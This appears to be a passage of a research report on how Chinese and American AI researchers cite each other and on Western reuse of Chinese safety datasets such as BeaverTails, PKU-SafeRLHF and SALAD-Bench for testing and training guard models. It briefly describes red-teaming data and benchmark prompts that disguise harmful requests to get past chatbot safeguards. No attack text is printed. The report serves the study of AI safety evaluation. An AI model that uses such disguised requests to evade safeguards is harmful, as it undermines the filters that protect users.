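The ratios broadly support Deng and colleagues. China's ratio is close to Britain's and below Germany's and India's, but above that of the United States. If China had the American ratio, its domestic share would be about 43% instead of 62%. By this rough measure, size explains about half of the difference between the two countries' domestic shares.

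The ratio is biased in favour of large countries because its maximum is lower for them. A home rate cannot exceed 100%, so a country with an expected rate of 27% cannot have a ratio above 3.7, however strongly its researchers prefer domestic work, while a country with an expected rate of 3.4% could have a ratio of 29.

The last column of the table avoids this ceiling by comparing odds, meaning the number of domestic citations for each foreign one. Top Chinese papers have about 1.6 domestic citations for each foreign one, 4.4 times the roughly 0.37 that China's size alone would predict. This puts China well above the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and below only India. Whether China's home bias is ordinary therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

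The same weakness affects the trend. Suppose Chinese researchers are always four times as likely to cite a Chinese paper as an equally relevant foreign one. When Chinese papers make up 5% of the literature, about 17% of their references are domestic, a ratio of 3.5. When Chinese papers make up 27%, about 60% of their references are domestic, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio falls by more than a third although the researchers' preference hasn't changed. This could explain some of the decline that Deng and colleagues found. Their other finding, that growth in output accounts for much of the rise in China's raw home rates, does not depend on the ratio falling.

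### Limits of the null model

The first-author rule can make a group's citation of its own work look like foreign use. For example, if a Tsinghua group cites a paper it co-wrote with a Stanford researcher who was first author, Deng and colleagues count this as Chinese use of American work.

The null model also does not account for field, so a shuffled paper on batteries can cite a paper on heart disease. This can make citations look biased toward the home country when they are not. Suppose a country writes half of all papers in materials science and a tenth of those in medicine, the two fields are equally large, and researchers cite at random within their own field. About 43% of the country's references would be domestic. A model that mixed the fields would predict 30%, giving a ratio of 1.4 even though the researchers have no national preference.

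Deng and colleagues acknowledge that when a country leads a field, much of the most relevant work is its own. China does specialise. Science Japan's *Science and Technology Indicators 2024* (2024) reports that China's citation rates are high in materials science, engineering and chemistry. Part of the Chinese home bias measured with the null model may therefore be sensible citation of the best available work.

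This explanation is less convincing for AI safety, where the United States publishes more papers than China. But Deng and colleagues combine all the sciences and give no separate result for AI. Their database of journal articles and reviews also leaves out many of the conference papers and preprints that AI researchers publish. It is still unknown whether Chinese safety researchers cite each other more than would be expected by chance.

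### Domestic share and foreign use

A country's domestic share of citations can rise without any drop in foreign citations. In the illustration based on NISTEP's shares, a Chinese safety paper has 22 domestic citations and 13 foreign ones. If domestic citations doubled to 44 because more people in China were working on safety, the domestic share would rise from 62% to 77%, but the paper would still have 13 foreign citations. CSET found something similar in AI, where foreign citations of top Chinese papers rose even though most of their citations were domestic.

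An ordinary level of home bias also wouldn't mean that foreigners use a lot of Chinese work. Even if Chinese researchers had no national preference, a paper with 13 foreign citations would have about a third as many as one with 37. A better way to measure use abroad is to count the foreign citations and compare them with the number expected by chance. In the invented world of 1,000 citations, papers from the other countries contain 600 citations, and 120 of these go to the large country. The number expected by chance is 180, so foreign researchers cite the large country's work a third less often than expected.

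## How often Chinese and American AI researchers cite each other

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often Chinese and American AI safety papers cite each other, although a few studies have related data. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI, which falls under the broad definition of safety. The median British paper has 14 citations, more than the median American one, and China and India have the lowest medians. The study also counts citations between the 692 papers, but uses them to compare topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) takes its citation counts for safety papers from Google Scholar, which gives a total for each paper but doesn't break it down by country.

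*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) builds its collection of safety papers partly from a list of laboratories that includes Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. The collection therefore probably contains few Chinese papers, and it would be a poor basis for a table of citations by country even if someone added the countries of the citing papers.

The evidence below therefore comes from AI in general, from language processing or from science as a whole. Safety researchers may have different habits.

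### Reference lists at NeurIPS

*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) offers the most direct comparison of Chinese and American reference lists in AI. The study started with the 9,460 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published from 2012 to 2021. It took their reference lists from Semantic Scholar and their authors' institutions from AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers.

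AMiner had no record of any author for 4,038 of the papers, which left 5,422. Zhao and colleagues then removed papers from the laboratories of large multinational companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba, because these papers rarely state which office the authors work in. They also removed papers from outside China, the United States and Europe, and papers with authors in more than one of these regions. This left 1,792 papers, or 19% of the original number. About 60% were American, 34% Chinese and 6% European.

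Chinese papers made up 9% of the references in American papers, while American papers made up 34% of the references in Chinese papers. The table also shows how often each country's authors cited their own country's work, and each share of references divided by the cited country's share of the 1,792 papers.

| | American authors | Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| References to American work | 41% | 34% |
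| Divided by the American share of papers (60%) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| References to Chinese work | 9% | 21% |
| Divided by the Chinese share of papers (34%) | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Chinese and American researchers under-cite each other. American work makes up 60% of papers but 34% of the references in Chinese papers, and Chinese work makes up 34% of papers but 9% of the references in American papers. By the same standard, American researchers also under-cite American work, which makes up 41% of their references. All four ratios of reference share to paper share are below 1 because the paper shares add up to 100% across the three regions and the reference shares do not. Many references must go to work from other countries, or to work that Zhao and colleagues could not assign to a region.

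Comparing how authors treat foreign and domestic work is more informative. Relative to the number of papers from each country, Chinese authors cite American work almost as often as Chinese work (0.57 and 0.62), while American authors cite Chinese work much less often than American work (0.26 and 0.68). By this comparison, American authors account for nearly all the neglect of foreign work.

The study's chart supports a different reading, in which Chinese authors are the unusual ones. According to its caption, Chinese papers are the least likely to cite American and European institutions. This fits the table, where American work makes up 34% of Chinese references and 41% of American ones. The caption also implies that European authors, for whom American work is foreign too, cite it more than Chinese authors do. Zhao and colleagues add that Europeans resemble Americans in citing few Chinese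 papers. This reading depends on Europeans being a neutral comparison, but the sample has only about 110 European papers, and Europeans may have their own reasons for favouring American work.

### How the choice of baseline changes the result

The two readings conflict mainly because 34% is a poor estimate of how much Chinese work there was to cite. Chinese institutions published 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021. Their share of the sample is about twice as high, probably because AMiner has better records of Chinese authors and because removing company laboratories excluded many American papers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the missing records probably inflate the number of Chinese papers. Papers also cite older work and work in other publications, and Chinese papers probably made up a smaller share of the older work.

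With 17.5% as the baseline, the American ratio for Chinese work rises from 0.26 to 0.51, and the Chinese ratio for Chinese work rises from 0.62 to 1.2. On this baseline, American authors seem to neglect Chinese work less, and Chinese authors seem to favour it. Europe's figures also suggest that the sample is a poor baseline. Among European authors' references, 14% are to European work, more than twice Europe's share of the papers. American authors also cite European work more often than Chinese work, although the sample has six times as many Chinese papers as European ones.

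The two groups can also be compared directly, without a baseline. American authors cite about 4.6 American papers for every Chinese one, while Chinese authors cite about 1.6, so the American ratio is 2.8 times the Chinese ratio. We cannot tell from this which group is responsible for the difference, because it would be the same if only American authors favoured their own country's work or if only Chinese authors did.

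Some of the separation may reflect when the papers were published. Zhao and colleagues combine ten years of papers, and the Chinese ones are probably newer on average. In a hypothetical example, Chinese work makes up 5% of the literature available to cite in 2014 and 20% in 2021. Three-quarters of the American papers are from 2014 and the rest from 2021, while the proportions are reversed for the Chinese papers. Even if researchers ignore nationality when choosing what to cite, Chinese work makes up about 9% of American references and 16% of Chinese ones. The actual figures are 9% and 21%. Comparing papers published in the same year would show how much of the gap remains.

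The study left out papers by joint American and Chinese teams, which probably cite both countries' work, so the two communities look more separate than they are. It also left out companies, including laboratories that matter a great deal in AI safety. If the researchers also assigned no region to cited company papers, references to Google's papers were not counted as American, and Chinese authors' use of American work is higher than 34%.

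Zhao and colleagues also warn that assigning papers by institution could make the division look smaller than it is. Some laboratories at American universities consist largely or entirely of students from China and may cite more Chinese work than other American groups do, yet their papers would count as American.

### Methods and datasets that divide the two communities

Total citation counts do not show where citations come from. Zhao and colleagues describe two methods that were cited often but spread little outside East Asia. PCANet, an image classification method from a laboratory in Singapore, had about 1,200 citations, largely from Chinese or other East Asian institutions. Deep Forest, an alternative to neural networks from Nanjing University, had more than 600, mostly from China.

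Their other examples concern research topics and ethics. Chinese researchers actively study how to follow people or objects through video and have built large benchmarks for it. In North America, criticism of the misuse of biometric data has led researchers to avoid such tasks. Americans are also far better represented than Chinese researchers at FAccT, a conference on fairness. Some of the missing American citations may therefore be to papers on topics that Americans choose not to study.

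One dispute involves Duke-MTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. Duke University withdrew it because the researchers had filmed students without their consent. Zhao and colleagues write that researchers in China continued to use it, and that a similar dataset from Tsinghua, Market-1501, remained in active use. Their evidence for continued use of the Duke dataset is weak, because two of the three papers they cite appeared in 2017 and 2018, before the 2019 letter they cite for the withdrawal. They also note that nobody who wrote the draft NeurIPS code of ethics worked in Asia, so Chinese researchers had little part in setting the conference's rules on such questions.

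These findings don't show that researchers avoid citing the other country on purpose, since they may not have come across its papers. *China-US divide extends to AI, both in research and real life*, a South China Morning Post report (Zhang, 2022), described under-citation as a sign of deliberate avoidance, but Zhao and colleagues make no such claim.

NeurIPS has also changed since 2021. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation on papers accepted in 2025, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. American authors now have much more Chinese work from the conference to cite than those in the study had.

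The overlap may shrink again. In March 2026 a new rule in the NeurIPS handbook barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott within four days, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations. In April a Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing at earlier conferences told The Wire China, for its article *The AI Science Separation* (2026), that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers that year. If Chinese researchers move to domestic conferences, their work could become less visible abroad.

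### Language processing research

*Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger set of papers, about 70,000 from the ACL Anthology. The Anthology is the main open archive for natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that studies how computers handle human language. Many researchers who work on the safety of language models publish in NLP journals and conferences. The study counts only citations from one paper in the archive to another.

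The researchers wrote software to extract each author's country from the text of the paper. It found no country for 14,818 papers. In a random sample of 1,000 that people checked by hand, the software had identified the countries exactly in 84.5% of cases. The researchers then calculated what share of one country's references goes to another country's work:

$$F(k,j)=\frac{\text{references in country } k\text{'s papers to papers from country } j}{\text{all references in country } k\text{'s papers}}$$

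When $k$ and $j$ are the same country, this is close to the home reference rate. Rungta and colleagues calculated it for the ten countries with the most papers. Authors in each country cited their own country's work most. They also cited a few other countries heavily, with an average of about 18% of references going to American work, 11% to British, 10% to German and 6% to Canadian. China is not in that group, although it is one of the ten largest producers. The researchers conclude that authors in the top five countries cite very little work from China, India, Spain or Italy.

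They also checked whether Chinese papers are cited less because they appear in less prominent places. In all 13 conferences, journals and workshops they compared, the median Chinese paper had fewer citations than the overall median for that venue, while the median American paper had more. Chinese papers were also below the median in most of the ten subfields. In three subfields where the two countries published similar numbers of papers, the Chinese medians were 29% to 43% lower.

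| Subfield | American papers | Median citations, American | Chinese papers | Median citations, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 82 | 7 | 65 | 4 |
| Dependency parsing | 96 | 10.5 | 68 | 7.5 |
| Relation extraction | 100 | 10 | 81 | 6 |

These comparisons do not adjust for the age of the papers. In this archive, the gap in average citations between the most and least cited of the ten countries is about 3.5 a year or two after publication and about 23 after fifteen years. The medians also include domestic citations, so they do not show how much of the Chinese shortfall is due to fewer American citations.

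Authors have spread their references more evenly between countries over time. Rungta and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country receives an equal share and approaches 1 when a single country receives everything. The average coefficient for the ten countries fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021. Over the same period, the gap in average citations between the most and least cited of the ten countries grew from 6.3 to 15.1. Both can happen because the total number of citations grew, so a smaller difference in shares can still mean a larger difference in citations per paper.

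Like the NeurIPS study, this one ends before ChatGPT and the rapid growth of research on large language models. It also covers only citations between papers in the archive, so it misses foreign citations from papers at NeurIPS or ICLR, even if those are most of the foreign citations a paper receives.

### Two large sources of citations for each other

Min and colleagues examined 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that each country's largest source of citations was its own researchers, but that China and the United States were also sizeable sources of citations for each other. American AI papers received more than half of their citations from abroad, while Chinese papers received half or less. Min and colleagues suggest that China's lower foreign share may reflect the size of its domestic audience more than the quality of its papers. These figures are compatible with the NeurIPS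 results, because two countries that publish so much can cite each other very often in total and still less often than their output would suggest.

### Citation across all the sciences

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, tried to separate national preferences from the other reasons why researchers cite one place more than another. They used 39.35 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022, from 3,794 cities in 95 countries, and removed authors' citations of their own work. Their formula predicts how many citations papers in city $i$ give to papers in city $j$:

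$$\text{expected citations}=C\times\theta_j\times\frac{n_i\times n_j}{d^{\beta}}\times f(t)\times\alpha$$

The two cities have $n_i$ and $n_j$ papers and are a distance $d$ apart, and $\beta$ measures how much distance matters. The function $f(t)$ describes how citations rise and then decline as a paper ages. $\theta_j$ measures how likely papers from city $j$ are to attract citations from anyone, whether because of their quality or the city's reputation. $C$ is the citing country's preference for the cited country, and $\alpha$ sets the overall level. For each citing country, the geometric mean of $C$ across cited countries is 1, so a value above 1 means a stronger preference than for a typical country.

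Geographic distance had very little effect. The highest estimate of $\beta$ for international citations was about 0.02, so doubling the distance would reduce citations by just over 1%. Distance therefore doesn't explain why Americans cite little Chinese work.

National preferences were much stronger. Researchers in most countries favoured domestic and American work. Their preference for Chinese work rose over the period but stayed below average. Chinese researchers' preference for American work was far stronger than American researchers' for Chinese work, and the pattern was similar across broad fields of science.

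Americans cite many Chinese papers, as NISTEP's ranking by American citations alone showed. Wu and colleagues write that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, and that citations flow largely in one direction. But a value near zero on their scale seems to mean an average preference rather than few citations, since below-average preferences are negative.

The formula also has a weakness that affects the estimates for China. Suppose researchers everywhere cite Chinese papers 20% less than the rest of the formula predicts. Lowering $\theta$ by 20% for every Chinese city would account for this, and would mean that the work attracts fewer citations in general. Lowering every country's $C$ for China by 20% would also account for it, but would look like a worldwide bias. Both changes predict exactly the same citations, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

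The answer depends on the model's starting assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume that the values for cities vary less than those for countries, which probably leads the model to treat a shared shortfall as national bias. The same problem affects the general preference for American work and the difference in how China and the United States cite each other. Differences between citing countries are more reliable. If Americans had a lower value for Chinese work than the Japanese did, a general difference in quality could not explain it, because both would be citing the same Chinese papers.

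Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not show personal bias. They also limited the model to the top 10% of cities and gave every citation the same weight, whether it was a passing mention or the basis of the new work.

### A growing shortfall in AI

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, applied a null model to AI research. They collected about 2 million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million papers from other fields that cite them. For each year they counted the citations between every pair of countries in both directions, so Chinese citations of American papers and American citations of Chinese papers both count toward what they call "knowledge exchange" between the two countries.

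They then generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, these networks kept each country's number of partners and its total citations given and received, but changed which countries exchanged them. Since 2008, China and the United States have exchanged more citations than any other pair of countries, and the number has kept growing. But it has been lower than the random networks predict, and the gap widened from 2000 to 2021. The two countries' joint papers followed the same pattern.

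Gallo and colleagues express the shortfall in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{\text{observed exchange}-\text{expected exchange}}{\text{standard deviation in the random networks}}$$

A measure like this can mislead when the number of citations is growing. If citations rose a hundredfold while the shortfall stayed at 20%, many tests would find the shortfall more statistically significant, and $z$ would fall even though the relationship had not changed.

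Their main null model largely avoids this problem. For a pair of countries with as many citations as China and the United States, its standard deviation is about as large as the expected number of citations, so the score $z$ is roughly the observed-to-expected ratio minus 1. It is about −0.3 if the countries exchange 7,000 citations when the model predicts 10,000, or 70,000 when it predicts 100,000. A falling score therefore means the shortfall has grown as a percentage of the expected number. The score also cannot go much below −1, so the shortfall never reaches the two standard deviations that researchers often require before calling a result significant.

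A second version of the calculation removes some of the random variation and shows a stronger divergence. Its scores are harder to interpret because a rise in the number of papers could lower them on its own. A third method, which swaps links between countries while keeping their totals the same, also supports the main findings.

The measure combines citations in both directions, so it cannot show whether Americans neglect Chinese work, Chinese researchers neglect American work, or both. Wu and colleagues' results suggest more neglect on the American side, but they cover all the sciences, not just AI.

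The AI papers in the study also end in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine learning papers from 2020 to 2024 to a decline in collaboration between China and the United States. Researchers usually cite their own joint papers, so fewer joint papers would probably mean fewer citations between the two countries. The 2026 paper measures collaboration, however, and does not show that citations fell.

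### Countries that are moving towards China

Some Western countries do not share the shortfall seen between China and the United States. Gallo and colleagues took the 30 countries that publish the most AI research and grouped them by how their collaboration and citation links had changed since 2000. A country "converges" with China if both kinds of link with it strengthen relative to the null model.

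| Change in links, 2000–2021 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, with no clear change towards or away from the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

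If safety researchers follow the pattern for AI as a whole, use of Chinese safety work may be growing faster in Canada or France than in Britain.

The groups show only the direction of change, so a country could move towards China for twenty years and still cite far more American work. The United States still had the wider reach, at least in joint papers. From 2017 to 2021, it had unusually strong collaboration links with 46 countries, while China had such links with 17, most of them neighbours or countries with historical ties.

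The grouping also depends on the method. When Gallo and colleagues compared only the start and end of the period, Australia and Spain had moved closer to both China and the United States.

Wu and colleagues found that, across the sciences, researchers in other countries generally preferred to collaborate with Americans before 2010, but that this preference then shifted towards China. Their preference for citing Chinese work also grew but remained below average.

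### How home bias can shrink while the shortfall grows

These results are compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that China's home bias had declined relative to chance, because the two studies compare different citations. Deng and colleagues measured how often Chinese researchers cite domestic rather than foreign work. Gallo and colleagues excluded domestic citations and measured how each country's foreign citations are divided among its partners.

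The invented example below uses 100 references in Chinese papers at each of two dates. From the first date to the second, China's share of the world's papers rises from 10% to 25%, and the American share falls from 30% to 20%.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| References to Chinese work | 40 | 50 |
| References to American work | 18 | 10 |
| References to work from elsewhere | 42 | 40 |
| Chinese work, observed-to-expected ratio | 4.0 | 2.0 |
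| American work, observed-to-expected ratio among foreign references | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Work from elsewhere, observed-to-expected ratio among foreign references | 1.05 | 1.09 |

At the earlier date, random citation would produce 10 references to Chinese work, but there are 40. At the later date, it would produce 25, but there are 50. The home bias ratio falls from 4 to 2, even though the number of domestic references rises.

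The ratio for American work uses only the foreign references. At the earlier date there are 60 of these, and the United States publishes a third of all foreign papers, so the number of references to American work expected by chance is 20. The actual number is 18. At the later date there are 50 foreign references, and the expected number is about 13, but the actual number is only 10. The shortfall grows from 10% to 25%, while work from other foreign countries is cited slightly more than expected by chance. Chinese authors have become less biased towards Chinese work by Deng and colleagues' measure, but they also cite American work less than before, relative to chance.

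The same result could arise without any change in how Chinese authors choose their references. As China publishes more, the number of American citations of Chinese work expected under the null model rises. If the actual number grows more slowly, citation between the two countries falls further below expectation. China's home reference ratio would also fall if Chinese authors kept giving the same share of their references to domestic work, because the share expected by chance would be larger.

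Deng and colleagues used journal articles from every science, while Gallo and colleagues studied AI, so China's home bias could have declined in science as a whole but changed differently in AI. Calculating both measures on the same AI papers, and counting Chinese citations of American work separately from American citations of Chinese work, would show whether Chinese or American authors account for more of the growing shortfall.

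## Reuse of Chinese safety datasets by Western developers and academics

Western companies rely on at least one Chinese safety dataset, BeaverTails, which Peking University released in 2023. IBM and ServiceNow test their guard models on it, and researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University trained a model on it in 2026. Most citation studies of AI end in 2021, too early to cover this reuse. The cases below show that reuse happens, but not how common it is, because nobody seems to have counted how many safety papers use Chinese data.

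### What BeaverTails contains

BeaverTails is a collection of questions and chatbot answers, which people labelled for harmfulness and helpfulness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) describes two releases. The first has 30,207 question-answer pairs, each labelled by one person. The second has 333,963 labels but only 99,734 different pairs, because about three people labelled each pair. When papers describe BeaverTails as a dataset of 330,000 examples, that figure is the number of labels.

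About 70 full-time annotators did the work in two stages. In the first, an annotator read a question and its answer together and decided whether the pair fell into any of 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime and theft
- violation of privacy
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical behaviour without violence
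- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law or safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A pair counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 14 categories. A pair with a harmful question can still be safe if the answer removes the risk, as when someone asks how to steal from a shop and the chatbot replies that theft is illegal and has serious consequences. About 55% of the labels in the larger release are "unsafe".

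In the second stage, annotators ranked several answers to the same question twice, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. The manual's rule was to ignore law and morality when judging helpfulness, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

At first the annotators did the whole task in one pass, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. After Ji and colleagues split the task in two, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

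PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset from the same group, also has safety labels and comparisons between answers. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the American software company ServiceNow, describes it as having 19 harm categories and three levels of severity.

### Why separate judgements are useful

When annotators can give only one ranking, choosing between a detailed answer to a dangerous question and a polite refusal means deciding how much danger the extra detail is worth. Two annotators could agree that the detailed answer is both more useful and more dangerous, yet rank the pair differently. Ranking usefulness and danger separately records that agreement and leaves the trade-off to the developer.

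The Peking University group designed a training method, Safe RLHF, to use both rankings. It is a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF first trains two scoring models. One gives each answer a reward $R$ for helpfulness, and the other gives it a cost $C$ for harm, which should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. It then adjusts the chatbot's parameters $\theta$ to solve:

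$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-R+\lambda C\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the chatbot's answers are too harmful on average, and falls once they are safe. In an invented example, a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, $R-\lambda C$ is 2 for the dangerous answer and 1.5 for the cautious one, so the dangerous answer scores higher. When $\lambda$ rises to 1, the cautious answer scores higher, with 2 against 1.

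Ji and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from Stanford. GPT-4 judged the new model's answers more helpful than the original's 86% of the time and more harmless 83% of the time. For a model trained on a single combined ranking, the figures were 65% and 69%. The two training runs also used different algorithms, so the separate rankings may not explain the whole difference.

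### From Anthropic's questions to IBM's tests

BeaverTails is partly American in origin. Ji and colleagues took the first question from each of Anthropic's published red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They added questions from Safety-Prompts, which Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua had made to assess Chinese language models. Alpaca-7B then generated several answers to each question. Peking University mainly contributed the labels and the labeling scheme.

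IBM used the result to test its own guard models. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, tested them on 3,021 pairs from BeaverTails and 2,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which together made up about 44% of the examples in IBM's tests for harmful content. IBM did not train on either dataset. It reports results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the filter flags):

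$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

IBM's larger model scored 0.776 on BeaverTails and 0.780 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the best of the nine models in the comparison on both.

ServiceNow depends on the two datasets even more. It trained its guard model, AprielGuard, entirely on synthetic data and tested it on 13,799 examples from BeaverTails and 16,266 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Together these make up two-thirds of the 44,699 examples in its tests for unsafe content. AprielGuard's F1 score was 0.84 on BeaverTails and 0.92 on PKU-SafeRLHF. ServiceNow also machine-translated the test sets into eight other languages and varieties, including German, Japanese and Canadian French.

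IBM's tests are less independent of its training data than they appear. For the human-labelled part of that data, IBM took 7,000 opening questions from Anthropic's conversations, paired them with answers from its own models and one other, and hired annotators in the United States. Padhi and colleagues say they prioritized test sets unlike the training data. But BeaverTails also takes opening questions from Anthropic's conversations, so the training and test data may share some identical or very similar questions, though the answers differ.

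### Developers that trained on the data

The clearest case of Western researchers training on Chinese safety data comes from Meta and Johns Hopkins. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that scores answers against whatever safety rules a developer writes. A film studio might allow descriptions of violence that a children's publisher would forbid, and most guard models cannot adapt to such differences without retraining.

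Jiang and colleagues taught their model to follow changing rules by keeping real conversations from BeaverTails and rewriting the rules for judging them. They had a language model divide each type of harm into narrower kinds, rank these by severity, and write stricter and looser versions of the rule. They kept a pair of rules only if they were 95% confident that more than 95% of the answers that broke the looser rule also broke the stricter one. They then trained their model to give the same answer a lower safety score under the stricter rule.

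The training data included 330,000 labels from BeaverTails, 83,000 comparisons from Safe RLHF and 185,000 comparisons that paired BeaverTails conversations with rewritten rules. Another 260,000 examples used conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, an American dataset, with categories of harm added or removed. The researchers took only 38,000 examples directly from WildGuardMix and 15,000 from an Nvidia dataset. The model scored 0.911 on BeaverTails and picked the safer answer in 76.3% of the Safe RLHF comparisons.

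Researchers outside China and the United States have also reused Chinese safety datasets. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Qatar, describes a filter trained on about 90,000 of the team's own examples and 50,000 from public datasets, including 44,000 from BeaverTails. The filter scored 0.86 on BeaverTails, the highest of twelve models, but its score of 0.91 on PKU-SafeRLHF was behind six of them. Training on BeaverTails may have taught the filter to agree with that dataset's annotators in particular.

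A second Qatari project reused conversations from Peking University's BeaverTails but replaced the annotators' labels. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, built a filter for Arabic and English using BeaverTails and several other public sources. They were concerned that labels in such datasets could be noisy or inconsistent, so they had a panel of language models rescore every example. The instructions for scoring safety included respect for Arab culture and Islamic values.

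| | Use in training | Use in testing | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padhi and colleagues, IBM | None | Both datasets | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| *AprielGuard*, ServiceNow | None | Both datasets | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Fatehkia and colleagues, FanarGuard (2B version, English) | BeaverTails, with new labels | Both datasets | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Fatehkia and colleagues, PAM | 44,000 BeaverTails examples | Both datasets | 0.86 | 0.91 |
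| Jiang and colleagues, Meta and Johns Hopkins | BeaverTails and Safe RLHF | Both datasets | 0.911 | Not reported |

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, scores 0.83 on BeaverTails and 0.93 on PKU-SafeRLHF in both Qatari papers. The FanarGuard paper describes WildGuard's own dataset, WildGuardMix, as a mixture of synthetic and real conversations labeled by GPT-4, and does not mention BeaverTails as a source. The scores are evidence that others tested WildGuard on Chinese data, but not that the Allen Institute trained the model on it.

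The guard models make little use of what was new about BeaverTails. A filter only has to decide whether an answer is harmful, so its developers can ignore the helpfulness rankings. IBM and ServiceNow also reduce the 14 categories to a single safe-or-harmful label, because datasets categorize harm differently. The separate rankings still help indirectly, since they keep the harm label from reflecting how useful the answer was.

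### SALAD-Bench and Chinese guard models

ServiceNow tested AprielGuard on 4,991 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory. These prompts disguise harmful requests to get past a chatbot's safeguards. They made up 28% of ServiceNow's tests for manipulation, and AprielGuard detected 96% of them.

ServiceNow also compared several ways of classifying harm, chose SALAD-Bench's list of 16 types for its own model, and generated unsafe training examples for each type. This is a greater influence than use in testing, because a classification from Shanghai helped determine what an American company trained its filter to detect. A search for Chinese examples in the training data would miss it.

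The Qatari researchers compared FanarGuard with MD-Judge, a guard model released by the SALAD-Bench team. MD-Judge averaged 0.85 in English, just behind WildGuard's 0.86, but only 0.29 in Arabic. *AprielGuard* lists MD-Judge in a table of features, with its licence marked as restrictive, but does not include it in the tests.

ServiceNow tested Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, which has a stricter setting that flags borderline content and a looser one that lets it through. The stricter setting had the highest score on BeaverTails, at 0.86, and the looser one had the highest on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 0.94. Qwen3Guard is a safety tool, so comparing against it counts as reuse of Chinese safety work. The Qatari researchers also used Qwen2.5 to score their training examples, but this does not count because Qwen2.5 is one of Alibaba's general models.

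### Where reuse is slight

The Safe RLHF training method seems to have spread less than the data. Jiang and colleagues trained on the comparisons, but they multiplied an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score instead of adjusting the weight $\lambda$ during training, as Safe RLHF does. They also trained chatbots with two algorithms other than the one in Safe RLHF.

The fullest extension of the method comes from its original developers. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a project of Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, adapts it to chatbots that can interpret images. The researchers report that training was highly unstable and that they often couldn't tell whether the data, the settings or the method itself had caused a failure. They added a limit to the optimisation to stabilise training. Another laboratory trying the method would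 face similar work before knowing whether the effort was worthwhile, but it could test a filter on BeaverTails with far less preparation.

None of the five papers lists FLAMES, Shanghai AI Laboratory's test of Chinese values, among its datasets. This is weak evidence that researchers neglect it, because the papers concern filters for English and Arabic, and FLAMES was designed for chatbots that answer in Chinese. Researchers who evaluate chatbots may use it more.

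### Why datasets travel more easily than arguments

To use BeaverTails as a test, IBM needed only the questions, the answers and a label for each pair. Its engineers did not have to accept the Peking University group's views on alignment or use the same categories of harm. FanarGuard's developers could keep the BeaverTails conversations and discard the labels. Using a theoretical argument takes more work, because researchers have to follow it, judge it and then change their own work in response. They may also drop the whole argument if they find half of it unconvincing.

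Guard model developers could also add BeaverTails to their English tests without translating it, because its annotators worked in English. Some of its questions came from Tsinghua's Safety-Prompts, so developers who used BeaverTails also used part of that dataset. IBM's paper names the Tsinghua work as a source of the questions, but ServiceNow's description of BeaverTails does not mention it.

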